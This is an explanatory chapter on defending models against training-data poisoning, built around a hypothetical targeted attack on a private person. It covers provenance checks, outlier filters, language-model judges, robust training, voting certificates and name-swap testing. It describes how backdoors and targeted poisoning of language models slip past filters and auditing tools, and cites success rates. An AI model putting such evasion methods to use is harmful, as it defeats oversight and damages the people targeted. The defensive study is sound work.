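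They also prove that a good test can't be robust if the attacker can match effects well. If A is the test's average advantage over guessing, then

A(clean data) + A(poisoned data) ≤ δ

where δ measures how far the poisoned texts' effects on the test differ from those the attacker wants to imitate. With perfect imitation, δ is zero, and a test that beats guessing by some margin on clean data must do at least that much worse than guessing on poisoned data.

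The experiments covered only fine-tuning. Even without poisoning, 64.7% would be weak evidence. A false positive could suggest to an employer that Dana was in the epilepsy data when she wasn't, and a false negative could defeat a justified complaint. A court that needs to know whether a company used her notes should ask to see the training data rather than rely on a test of the model.

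## Provenance checks and filtering before training

Developers may be able to stop an attack on Dana Orlic by examining training data before training a model on it. They can check each record's provenance, meaning where it came from, who supplied it and what changes people made to it. They can also look for signs of poisoning in the record itself, whatever its source.

### One false record in a careful pipeline

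Suppose Dana's lender takes every reasonable precaution, and a dishonest employee enters the first of the twenty invented defaulters. The lender records which branch's loan system the entry came from and, because employees have to log in, which account created it. The account probably identifies the person, unless somebody stole the password.

The system then computes a hash of the record, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The employee's account signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that this account approved exactly this record and that nobody has changed it since. If a colleague later converts the borrower's monthly income to an annual figure, the lender keeps the old version and adds the new one as a separate signed entry. In a common design, each entry in the log also covers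 the hash of the entry before it,

h_i = H(entry_i, h_{i−1})

where H is the hash function. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, so nobody can secretly rewrite the log as long as someone else has a copy of the latest hash.

Before retraining, the lender compares the data with last month's snapshot. A loan that supposedly went bad two years ago should already be in that snapshot, so twenty old defaults that appear at once need an explanation. An employee could avoid notice by adding the borrowers gradually. The lender also holds back anything suspicious until a person has looked at it.

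The false record can pass every one of these checks even though the borrower doesn't exist. The checks show that the employee's account supplied the record and that nobody tampered with it afterwards. They work better if the employee tries to relabel old records, because the signatures then no longer match. They also identify the account that supplied each record, which may deter some people. Once the lender discovers one false record, it can find everything else that account supplied.

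A lender can also partly check whether its records are true. Every real loan involves a payment to the borrower, so a program can compare the training data with the payment ledger and reject any record of a default on a loan the lender never paid out. This would catch all twenty invented borrowers, unless the employee can also falsify the ledger. It wouldn't help with records the lender buys from another company, and no ledger exists for what people write about Dana on the web.

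### What official guidance recommends

*AI Data Security* (2025) describes a similar pipeline. The US National Security Agency wrote this guide with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend recording where data came from in a signed, append-only database, where whoever makes a revision also signs it. If the database fails its certificate check when training starts, the developer should abort the run and audit the data. The agencies also say that organisations using other people's datasets or models should consider demanding a formal certificate that these are free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this certificate much weaker, since a supplier who has never looked for poison can honestly sign it.

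When a dataset is published as a list of web addresses, someone can buy lapsed domains on the list and replace the pictures. To catch this, the agencies want curators to publish hashes and downloaders to reject anything that doesn't match. NIST recommends the same check. For Wikipedia, the agencies suggest copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them before the snapshot is released. They acknowledge that the review depends on trusted volunteers who can recognise a malicious edit.

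Ordinary web pages are harder to protect because no curator has checked them, there is no original version to hash, and legitimate pages change often. The agencies recommend relying on consensus for these pages. For example, a developer might trust a picture's caption only if the same picture and caption appear together on many websites, because an attacker would then have to poison many sites.

Consensus makes sense for widely known facts but could backfire for a private person. Suppose a developer accepts a claim about someone only if five websites make it. The developer would then reject a local newspaper's accurate article about Dana's business but accept an accusation that an attacker had posted under articles on five blogs. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data until there are better ways to establish trust. They describe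 filtering at this scale as "a best-effort endeavor" and say that prescribing precise methods is currently impractical.

Two of their other suggestions don't suit targeted attacks. One is to treat abrupt, dramatic changes in the data as more likely to come from an attacker, but the twenty records against Dana moved the overall default rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The other is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. That would help with a simple vote among similar borrowers, but in experiments by Clarke and colleagues, a certain kind of clean data made a backdoor much stronger. NIST is more pessimistic and calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against". It suggests access controls, data cleaning and provenance records to reduce some of the risk.

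None of this is compulsory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint guide, and NIST describes its report as voluntary guidance. The joint guide is mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, although parts address the companies that build large models.

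Those companies publish so little about their data that it is hard to tell how far they follow the advice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment of what AI developers disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about it. Some of the fall may come from new questions and newly covered companies, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A low score also doesn't prove bad practice, since a developer could sign and hash every record without telling anyone, but neither Dana nor a lender that buys a model can check whether it does.

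### Separating comments from the pages around them

The web filters described earlier score whole pages, so Graf and colleagues suggest that the programs that extract text from those pages should either drop comments or filter them separately. Dropping them all would completely prevent poisoning through comments, but it would also remove the useful answers and corrections that people post under articles. Separate filters would assess each comment on its own, though a fluent lie might still pass.

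Graf and colleagues also propose flagging pages where anyone can post without an account, or giving them less weight in training. In the earlier example, eleven documents say that Dana went bankrupt and ten say that she went freelance. If the bankruptcy claims all come from open comment sections and the developer gives those pages a weight w, the loss on the disputed word becomes

−11w log p − 10 log(1 − p)

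where p is the probability of "bankrupt". It is lowest at p = 11w / (11w + 10). A weight of 0.1 cuts p from 52% to about 10%. To get back to 52%, the attacker would need 110 poisoned pages in the collection. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, that means trying about 85,000 pages and posting some 2,900 comments, which is ten times the work but still feasible for an automated program.

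The benefit disappears if the ten accurate documents about Dana also come from open pages, as they might for a tiler whose web presence is mostly customer reviews and local forum posts. The developer then reduces their weight as much as that of the poisoned documents, and p returns to 52%.

A third proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat the page as riskier if new comments have appeared in between. This could expose a sudden campaign, such as the same accusation appearing on hundreds of old pages within a month. But honest readers also comment on old pages, and a page crawled for the first time has no earlier copy. A patient attacker could also wait until the comment is no longer new.

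Graf and colleagues didn't test these measures, so it isn't clear how much poison or good text they would remove. Website owners could also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. A few software companies might make a big difference, since WordPress was on 85% of the pages with comments and about 79% of those where people could post without an account.

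### Looking for records that don't fit

Private datasets are small enough for a closer look at each record. An outlier filter scores each record by how unusual it is and removes those above a threshold. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied five such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They write the score as s_β(x, y), where x is the record's features, y is its label and β is whatever the filter has calculated from the whole dataset, such as averages.

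| Filter | Records it removes |
|---|---|
| Distance to the average | Those far from the average record with the same label |
| Slab | Those far from that average along the line joining the averages of the two labels |
| Loss | Those that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Main patterns (SVD) | Those whose features don't follow the main correlations in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | Those far from their five closest neighbours |

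The twenty invented defaulters look like reliable borrowers, so the slab and loss filters are the most likely to find them. But twenty of the 200 real borrowers who resemble Dana also defaulted, and their records look so much like the invented ones that no threshold can reliably separate the two groups. If a filter removes all forty, the remaining 180 similar borrowers include no defaulters, and the crude scorer puts Dana's risk at 0%. She gets her loan, but the lender underestimates the risk for every self-employed tiler like her.

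The nearest-neighbour filter would probably miss all the false records. They all resemble Dana, so they also resemble one another, and each has close neighbours. An attacker targeting one person has to use records that resemble that person, and this resemblance also makes the filter classify them as normal.

Koh and colleagues showed that such filters can fail badly when an attacker plans for them. The filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried. The researchers then designed attacks to pass the filters, adding poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data. These attacks raised the error rate of a spam detector from 3% to 24%, and that of a model that judges film reviews from 12% to 29%.

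One of their methods puts many poisoned records in a few places. They prove that for logistic regression and two-class support vector machines, two distinct records, one for each label and each repeated as often as necessary, can produce any model that a more varied set of poisoned records could. The proof assumes that the set of records that can pass the filters is fixed and has a suitable shape.

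In another method, the attacker first chooses "decoy parameters", which fit the training data well but perform badly on new cases. The attacker then looks for records that would make training settle on those parameters and that stay within the filters' limits. Because the poisoned records fit the resulting model, discarding high-loss records won't necessarily remove them. This loss filter works much like TRIM, the defence that removed most of the harm from the poisoned drug-dose models, so TRIM's success there may not be good evidence that it would stop an attacker who expects it.

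These attackers knew the clean data, the test cases and the training procedure, and aimed to reduce the overall accuracy of linear classifiers. But an attack on one person doesn't need to do as much damage and can use far fewer records. NIST notes that filtering works better when the poison makes up a fairly large share of the data.

Testing each record's effect on accuracy has a similar weakness. NIST describes a method that leaves a record out if adding it makes the model less accurate. In the crude scorer, one false default moves Dana's estimated risk from 10% to 10.4%, so her loan is still approved and accuracy doesn't change. It takes twelve to push her over the 15% limit. A developer who tests the twenty records one at a time might therefore accept them all.

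A tight cluster of poisoned records may be easier to detect because it can contain near-duplicates, which the NSA guide recommends finding with methods such as approximate matching. These methods should catch the exact copies that Alparslan used to reverse predictions. Records of twenty invented tilers with somewhat different incomes and debts would be harder to tell from real ones.

### A language model as judge

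For text, a developer can ask a language model to read each record and decide whether it looks harmful or out of place. The instructions might describe a known attack or just ask for anything suspicious. A simpler filter flags records containing words that are much more common in the training set than in a trusted collection. If fifty rental applications in the training set name Dana Orlic and the trusted collection never does, this filter should easily find the backdoor triggered by her name, but it would miss the concealed "James Bond" backdoor described earlier.

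In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught every example of a crude backdoor that relied on the made-up word "BadMagick". But neither stopped the researchers' own attack, which made models favour a chosen country, religion or politician. The filters caught at most 6% of its poisoned examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. The versions that had no information about the attack wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean dataset, so they barely distinguished poison from ordinary text.

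The favourable sentiment persisted despite eleven defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every answer. After paraphrasing, GPT-4.1 still named Ronald Reagan in 60% of its answers to questions about a favourite, compared with 80% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data. Models trained on clean data almost never named him. Draganov and colleagues call such reductions marginal, but this understates the effect in some cases. Paraphrasing cut the figure from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, and a classifier trained on examples of the poison itself cut the figure for Stalin to zero, though it failed for the other three targets.

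The main experiments favoured the attacker because every training example was poisoned. In further tests with mixed data, the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples, with 2,000 among 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An outsider who can place only a few records in a large collection therefore couldn't expect similar results. Draganov and colleagues suspect that the attack relies on models having learned, in pretraining, to associate famous subjects with particular ways of writing. If so, it might not work against Dana, because models would have no such associations with her name. The experiments also used only favourable sentiment, and the researchers didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern that the filters missed.

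When the researchers asked the trained model directly about its preferences, a second model flagged that "something is off" in every evaluation of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective when the sentiment appeared only after a trigger, and Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones in either case. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Anthropic expected narrow backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

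*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a small research model misaligned.

### Rewriting removes nonsense but keeps claims

Graf and colleagues also tested whether rewriting web pages with a language model, as some developers do before training, would remove poison as a side effect. They planted four kinds of poisoned text in pages that had already passed the quality filters, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The table shows how often the planted material remained after paraphrasing.

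| Planted text | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by random characters | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated question | 1.0% |
| A trigger in an exchange with a harmful answer | Trigger 6.7%, harmful answer 70.0% |
| A fluent claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting documents with a model is a strong defence against nonsense text. If only 1.2% of poisoned documents survive rewriting, an attacker needs about 16 million attempts to place 250 of them, up from 190,000. For a fluent false claim, the number rises only to about 290,000, because the researchers told the model to change the wording but keep the meaning, which often preserves the false claim.

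The rewriting also broke the question-and-answer format in many cases, and only 34.3% of pages kept the claims in that format. That might weaken an attack that depends on the format, but a sentence about Dana's bankruptcy doesn't need it. The trigger in these tests was a meaningless string that a writer would naturally drop as an error. A person's name is part of the meaning, so a good paraphrase of "Dana Orlic went bankrupt in 2019" would almost certainly keep it.

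A plain lie about a person is just as hard for the other filters to detect. It can be grammatical, relevant to the page and no longer than an ordinary comment. A judge can recognise "gravity does not exist in Australia" as false because it has learned some physics, but it has learned nothing about Dana that would contradict a claim of bankruptcy. It could flag every damaging statement about a named person, but it would also flag court reports, accurate biographies and honest complaints about bad workmanship.

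### The cost of checking claims about people

The remaining option is to check the claims. The NSA guide recommends cross-verification and fact-checking but gives no estimate of the cost. Suppose a collection of a billion pages contains ten million damaging claims about private people. If a human checker needs twenty minutes for each and earns $30 an hour, checking them all takes 3.3 million hours and costs $100 million. A language model with a search tool might do it for two cents a claim, or $200,000. All these numbers are guesses, but they suggest that a large developer could afford an automated check.

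Even a fairly accurate program would make many mistakes. Suppose 10,000 of the ten million claims are planted lies, the rest are true, and the program classifies 95% of each correctly. It would remove 9,500 lies and about 500,000 true statements, and miss 500 lies. Having people recheck everything the program rejected would take another 170,000 hours, or about $5 million at the same wage.

The checker also needs a reliable source to check claims against. Bankruptcy is one of the easier accusations to check, because many countries keep an official register, but the checker must still confirm that the register covers the right place and period and that an entry refers to the same Dana Orlic. No register can show whether she left a customer's bathroom unfinished. If the program searches the web instead, it may find the attacker's other posts and count them as confirmation.

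A developer could avoid most of this work by leaving out damaging claims about private people unless they come from an identifiable publisher, such as a court or a newspaper. Provenance shows who is answerable for a claim, though not whether the claim is true. This filter would also remove honest warnings about rogue builders and let through newspapers' mistakes. But details such as a particular tiler's past bankruptcy add little to a general-purpose chatbot.

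For models that score applications, developers can often remove names from the training data. The NSA guide recommends replacing sensitive details with realistic fake ones to protect privacy, which would also prevent a model from learning to reject the name "Dana Orlic". Replacing names would not counter the twenty invented defaulters, because their records don't contain her name.

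## Robust training and what it can guarantee

Some poisoned records will pass every check, as the twenty invented defaulters might. Developers can choose a training method that limits how far a few false records can change the result. Some of these methods provide a certificate, a proof that a particular prediction can't change unless an attacker poisons more than a stated number of training records.

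### Discarding records that fit badly

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM alongside their attack on drug-dose predictions. It works on models that predict a number. The developer has N records and believes n of them are genuine. TRIM first fits a model to n records picked at random. It then measures how far each of the N records is from the model's prediction, keeps the n that are closest, and refits the model to those. It repeats the measuring and refitting until the error stops falling. False records stand out more as the model improves, and removing them improves it further.

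TRIM kept the squared error within 1% of its level without poison against the strongest attacks in the 2018 paper. Older methods for handling outliers did much worse. On the house price data, the attack had multiplied the error of ridge regression by 60. A method called RANSAC left the error 4.66 times too high, and Huber regression more than tripled the error of the undefended model. Those methods are designed for random mistakes far from the rest of the data, but the poisoned records looked much like genuine ones.

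Jagielski and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. If there are α poisoned records for each genuine one, the best solution to TRIM's problem fits at least (1 − α)n of the genuine records with an average squared error no more than

1 / (1 − α)

times that of a clean model, for regression without a penalty on large weights. For α = 0.2 the factor is 1.25. TRIM improves its answer step by step and may stop before it reaches the best solution, so the proof doesn't strictly cover its actual output.

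This limit does little to protect one person. With twenty poisoned records among 100,000, it allows the model to fit twenty genuine records arbitrarily badly, and it covers only the average over the others. The prediction for a new applicant could be badly wrong even if the limit held. TRIM also needs an estimate of how many records are false. If the lender adapted the method to defaults and discarded the twenty worst-fitting records, it would probably remove mostly genuine ones, since some of its 10,000 real defaulters also looked like good risks. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM only against attacks that aimed to harm everyone's predictions.

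### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a vote among models, which can protect a single decision from poisoned data. The method splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A hash of each record determines which part it goes to, so adding a record never moves another. Every model votes on each new case, and the most common answer becomes the decision.

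Suppose Dana's lender trains 51 models this way, and they vote 40 to 11 to approve her. Each poisoned record reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote. Fourteen poisoned records could turn 14 approvals into refusals, but that leaves 26 to 25, which is still a majority. A vote of 27 to 24 withstands only one, because two would make it 25 to 26. With two possible answers and an odd number of models, the certificate is

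(votes for the winner − votes for the loser) / 2, rounded down.

Dana would need a vote of at least 46 to 5 to be safe from all twenty invented defaulters. Even a unanimous vote withstands only 25 invented records. An altered record counts as two changes, because the new version may go to a different part than the old one, so the 40 to 11 vote withstands only seven alterations.

The certificate holds however cleverly the attacker chooses the records, and the lender can calculate it without clean data. If the models vote 40 to 11 to refuse Dana and the attacker added no more than 14 records, she would have been refused without them too. If the vote is 26 to 25, one false record could have changed the decision. An applicant who knew the margin could tell whether a few false records might explain a refusal. The certificate doesn't show that the decision is right, because the models can refuse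 a reliable borrower by a wide margin for reasons other than poisoning.

Borderline applicants get the weakest guarantee. If each model has a 90% chance of approving an applicant, about 46 of the 51 will approve, and the vote withstands twenty poisoned records. If each has a 55% chance, about 28 will approve, and the vote withstands only two poisoned records.

### What voting costs

Each of the 51 models learns from about 1,960 borrowers instead of 100,000, so it will usually be less accurate. The table shows this trade-off in Levine and Feizi's experiments. The last column gives the number of added or deleted records at which half of all test cases were still both correct and certified.

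| Data | Models | Accuracy without poison | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

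Using more models raises the highest possible certificate, but on the harder tasks the models made so many mistakes that the typical certificate shrank. For comparison, a single standard network trained on all of CIFAR-10 usually exceeds 90% accuracy. Training the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes of computing in total, and training the 1,000 models took about five hours. Every later decision needs a prediction from every model, which takes little computing for a loan application but a lot for a chatbot.

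Voting can make an attack easier. Splitting the data leaves each of the 51 models with about four of the 200 borrowers who resemble Dana. If the lender uses the crude scorer, one defaulter among four means a risk of 25%, above the 15% limit, so a model that has even one of the twenty genuine defaulters will usually refuse her. A random split would put those twenty in about 17 models, so Dana would be approved by 34 votes to 17. An attacker could then get her refused with nine false defaulters, each in a different approving model, compared with the twelve needed against a single scorer that used all the data.

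The trade-off is much better if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn from the features of every record, and only the labels have to be divided among them. With this method, 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 were 89% accurate and withstood 392 label changes. This version would suit a lender whose employees can mark old loans as defaults but can't invent borrowers.

### Getting more from fewer models

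Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that one poisoned record is always enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many label changes it takes to change each model's vote. In the 27 to 24 vote, an attacker has to change two models' votes. If the two easiest to change need five label changes each, the attack takes ten, and the certificate rises from one to nine.

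They can calculate this number exactly for one kind of very wide neural network with two possible answers. With a strong enough limit on each record's influence, its prediction is the sign of

Σ y_i Q_i

where y_i is the label of record i, written as +1 or −1, and Q_i measures how similar that record is to the new case. The attacker's best plan is to change the labels that contribute most to the current answer, starting with the largest, until the sign changes. Counting those changes gives the certificate.

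With this approach, ten models on CIFAR-10 withstood 219 label changes in at least half of the correctly classified cases, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. A single model often did better than a vote among models of the same type. One trained on all the CIFAR-10 data still had some certified correct predictions after 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the data, whereas Levine and Feizi's method had none beyond 500. Splitting the data can lose robustness that a single model already has, as it did with the crude scorer. But these certificates cover only label changes, so they would not protect Dana from invented borrowers, and they are exact only for infinitely wide networks.

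Voting is harder to use when the records are linked. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, a 2026 paper, studies models that classify items partly by their connections, as a lender might with linked bank accounts. On one standard dataset, dividing the labels among 100 models cut accuracy to just over 20%. Further training on labels that models had guessed generally restored it to 70–80%. But when the attacker could change both labels and links, the method could use only about ten models and certified almost no predictions against even a single change.

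*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) offers exact certificates for ordinary training, so the developer wouldn't need to split the data. It treats certification as an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Such problems can become very slow to solve as the data grow. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method of this type was practical only for a few hundred training records.

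### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, including the poisoned ones. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) gives the standard definition. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes O,

Pr[A(D₀) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D₁) ∈ O] + δ

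The probabilities come from random noise in the training. When δ is zero, the method has pure ε-privacy.

Let O be all the trained models that would refuse Dana, and p the probability that training on clean data produces one of them. With pure ε-privacy, adding one poisoned record can raise this probability to at most e^ε p. Adding another can multiply the result by e^ε again. After k poisoned records,

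probability of refusal ≤ e^(kε) p

If p is 5%, ε is 0.1 and k is 10, the bound is e × 5%, or about 13.6%. With ε = 1, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound is far above 100% and guarantees nothing. For the twenty invented defaulters, ε has to be below about 0.15 to keep the bound under 100%. If a dishonest lender supplied 10,000 records to a shared training scheme, ε would have to be below about 0.0003.

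Borderline applicants again get less protection. If clean training would produce a model that refuses someone 40% of the time, the bound for the same ten records at ε = 0.1 is 109%, which is useless. The rule also applies to approvals, whose probability can fall from 60% to no less than 22%, so the refusal probability can't exceed 78%, a much weaker guarantee than 13.6%.

The usual way to get differential privacy in a neural network is to shorten any record's gradient that exceeds a set length, then add random noise to the sum of the gradients. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains why this can also weaken an attack. Poisoned records tend to have larger gradients than clean ones, and their gradients point in different directions. Shortening limits the size of these gradients, and the noise makes the difference in direction matter less.

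Private training often resists poisoning better than its formal guarantee implies. In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019), attacks succeeded once the attacker poisoned enough examples, but they did less damage than the theory allows. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) suggests this is because the guarantee covers the worst case, which rarely occurs in practice. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes an early study in which private training gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks, but its results against backdoors were not promising.

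*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) calls differential privacy "both a strong and a weak defense", because it works whatever the attacker's goal but requires noise and a limit on how much the attacker can change. The noise is the main obstacle for a lender. The private credit model described earlier used an ε of 10 and was already not much better than guessing. At that ε, the bound puts no meaningful limit on how much even one added record could change Dana's chance of being refused.

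### The best any training method can do

Learning theorists study how much damage targeted poisoning can do to the best possible training method. In the game from Chornomaz and colleagues described earlier, an attacker who knows the target case can alter a share η of the training sample. The learner's excess error is how much more often it gets the target wrong than the best rule in a chosen family would. The family's complexity, d, is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers with 20 features, d is 21.

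Earlier work had shown that if some rule in the family is always right, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. When no rule is perfect, the √(dη) rate mentioned earlier applies, which Chornomaz and colleagues proved in 2025 apart from logarithmic factors. Lending belongs to the second case because two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes. With d = 21 and a poison rate of 0.02%, dη is 0.42% but √(dη) is 6.5%, so a little poison can do disproportionate damage when the outcome is uncertain.

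A learner can reach this rate only by making some random choices. Suppose 10,000 past borrowers have identical files and about half of them defaulted. No rule can predict the next such borrower better than a coin toss. If the model follows the majority, an attacker who knows the next borrower's true outcome can change labels until the majority is wrong. Changing 100 labels, or 1%, is enough in about 95% of samples, which raises the error rate from 50% to about 98%.

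A learner that follows the majority of 101 randomly chosen records is much harder to fool. On average, only about one of those records is poisoned, and one changed label matters only when the count is almost tied. The error rate rises to about 58%. The excess error of 8 percentage points is close to 10%, the square root of the 1% poison rate.

The learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. It can calculate a probability of predicting "default", draw a random number r between 0 and 1, and predict "default" if r is below that probability. If poison can lower the probability from 50% to 42%, an attacker who knows r can change the prediction only when r falls between 0.42 and 0.50, which happens 8% of the time.

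For a family of m rules, Chornomaz and colleagues use a method from differential privacy. It picks each rule h with a probability proportional to

exp(−t L(h)), where t = √(log m / η)

and L(h) is the rule's error rate on the training data. Altering a share η of the records changes each error rate by at most η, so it multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(2tη). With 1,000 candidate scoring rules and twenty altered records among 100,000, that factor is about 1.08, so a 5% chance of refusal could become at most 5.4%.

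This guarantee is strong, but the chosen rule's average error on the training data can be up to 3.7 percentage points above the best rule's. That is a lot for a lender with a default rate of 10%, because predicting that everyone would repay would be wrong about only 10% of its borrowers. A family of 1,000 rules is also tiny compared with what a neural network can represent.

The general result is less useful as a practical guarantee. For d = 21 and a poison rate of 0.02%, the proven upper limit on the excess error is above 100%, while the lower limit is about 0.2% for a large enough training set. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem if the poison rate stays the same. The theory also averages over randomly drawn targets, so a small excess error could fall almost entirely on borderline applicants like Dana.

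### Certificates for language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token affects the ones after it. A certificate for the tenth token is therefore no use if the attacker can change the second. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by defining two guarantees. Stability means the attacker can't change any token in a stretch of text. Validity means the attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful phrase, even if other words change.

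Suppose 51 models vote on the word after "Dana Orlic went", with 31 votes for "freelance", 14 for "abroad" and 6 for "bankrupt". Nine poisoned records could make "abroad" win by 23 to 22, so the stability certificate is eight. Thirteen could make "bankrupt" beat "freelance" by 19 to 18, so the validity certificate, which would matter more to Dana, is twelve.

Ghitu and Wicker's largest test used 50,000 examples of AI agents calling software tools. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on a different 100 examples, and had the copies vote on which tool to call. For the typical request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to change the result of the vote. The vote picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies one after another on a single graphics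 processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one copy. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this almost six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the minimum number of poisoned examples needed for the typical request fell to 163.

Longer answers were much harder to certify. With 20 models of one to four billion parameters, trained on people's preferences between answers, the basic vote guaranteed only about the first six tokens against one poisoned record, and half a token or less on average against nine. A more elaborate vote raised these figures to about eight tokens and one token, respectively. Validity certificates lasted longer, ruling out the start of a chosen harmful answer for 20 to 25 tokens against one poisoned record and for about eight or nine tokens against nine records.

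Voting also reduced the success of real attacks far larger than those the certificates cover. The researchers altered 10% of the preference data to plant a chosen subject, such as Tesla, in the models' answers. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.73% of the time against the vote. The success rate fell in every combination of model and subject they tested.

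These certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so if that model had already learned that Dana went bankrupt, they might all repeat it, and the claim would then get the highest possible certificate. Protecting against poisoned web pages would mean pretraining many models on separate parts of the web, and there seems to be no published certificate for a large language model trained this way. The approach might work against some backdoors. If each of 51 models needed the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used, controlling a majority of 26 models would take 6,500 documents. But each model would learn from only a fifty-first of the text, and every answer would require running all 51.

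### Protecting the easiest targets first

Robust training reduces accuracy or increases computing time for everyone, although some people are much easier to target than others. Xu and colleagues argue that developers should identify the most vulnerable cases in advance and protect those first, since a targeted attack leaves no clear trace in overall statistics. One of their measures of vulnerability, the poisoning distance, can be calculated from the finished model without the training data, so a lender could use it on a model it had bought.

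A lender that uses voting can also rank applicants by their certificates. It could send every refusal with a certificate below, say, five to a member of staff, who would check the most similar borrowers' records against payments or original documents. For linear classifiers, the method of Gupta and colleagues can identify a small set of labels that could have decided the case. They suggest that people could use this set to contest a decision if any of the labels is wrong. This would give Dana something specific to dispute, if the lender let her or an independent reviewer see those records.

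A ranking can't show that the remaining applicants are safe. Even against the least vulnerable aeroplane pictures, attacks succeeded 47% of the time. The measures Xu and colleagues propose also require a clean model to start from. If the false records are already in the data, the model may refuse Dana so consistently that her case looks like one of the hardest to attack.

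## Testing, tracing and repairing a trained model

Developers usually judge a finished model by its accuracy on cases it didn't train on. Suppose a lender tests its scoring model on 10,000 past applications and the model gets 90% right. If poisoning reverses only the decision about Dana Orlic, accuracy changes by at most 0.01 percentage points. A different random sample of 10,000 applications would typically change it by about 0.3 points, so someone has to test the targeted person's case to find an attack on one person.

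### Submitting the same case under different names

Suppose a letting agent suspects that Dana's name triggers a backdoor in the agent's language model. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may accept an application one time and reject it the next. The agent submits Dana's application 100 times under her name and 100 times under other names, changing nothing else. The model rejects it 40 times under her name and 20 times under the others.

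Chance alone makes such a gap vary, with a standard error of

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rejection rates and n is the number of submissions on each side. Here that is 6.3 points. The gap of 20 points is more than three times as large, and chance would produce one that big only about twice in a thousand tests. With 20 submissions on each side, 8 rejections against 4 would be the same gap, but the standard error would be 14 points and the result could easily be luck.

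For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the agent needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

submissions on each side.

| Rejected under other names | Rejected under Dana's name | Submissions needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 20% | 60% | 20 |

A backdoor that nearly always causes a rejection would show up after a handful of tries. Checking everyone is harder because if the agent tests 1,000 applicants at the 5% significance level, about 50 will look suspicious by chance. Correcting for this raises the number of submissions needed per applicant from 79 to about 240.

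Models react differently to names for many reasons, so a real difference between names doesn't prove poisoning. To check whether Dana's name stands out, the agent should measure the rejection rate for each of many similar names. If nothing sets her name apart, there is a 1% chance that it has the highest rejection rate among 100 names. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a test adds nothing, so the agent has to vary the application slightly instead.

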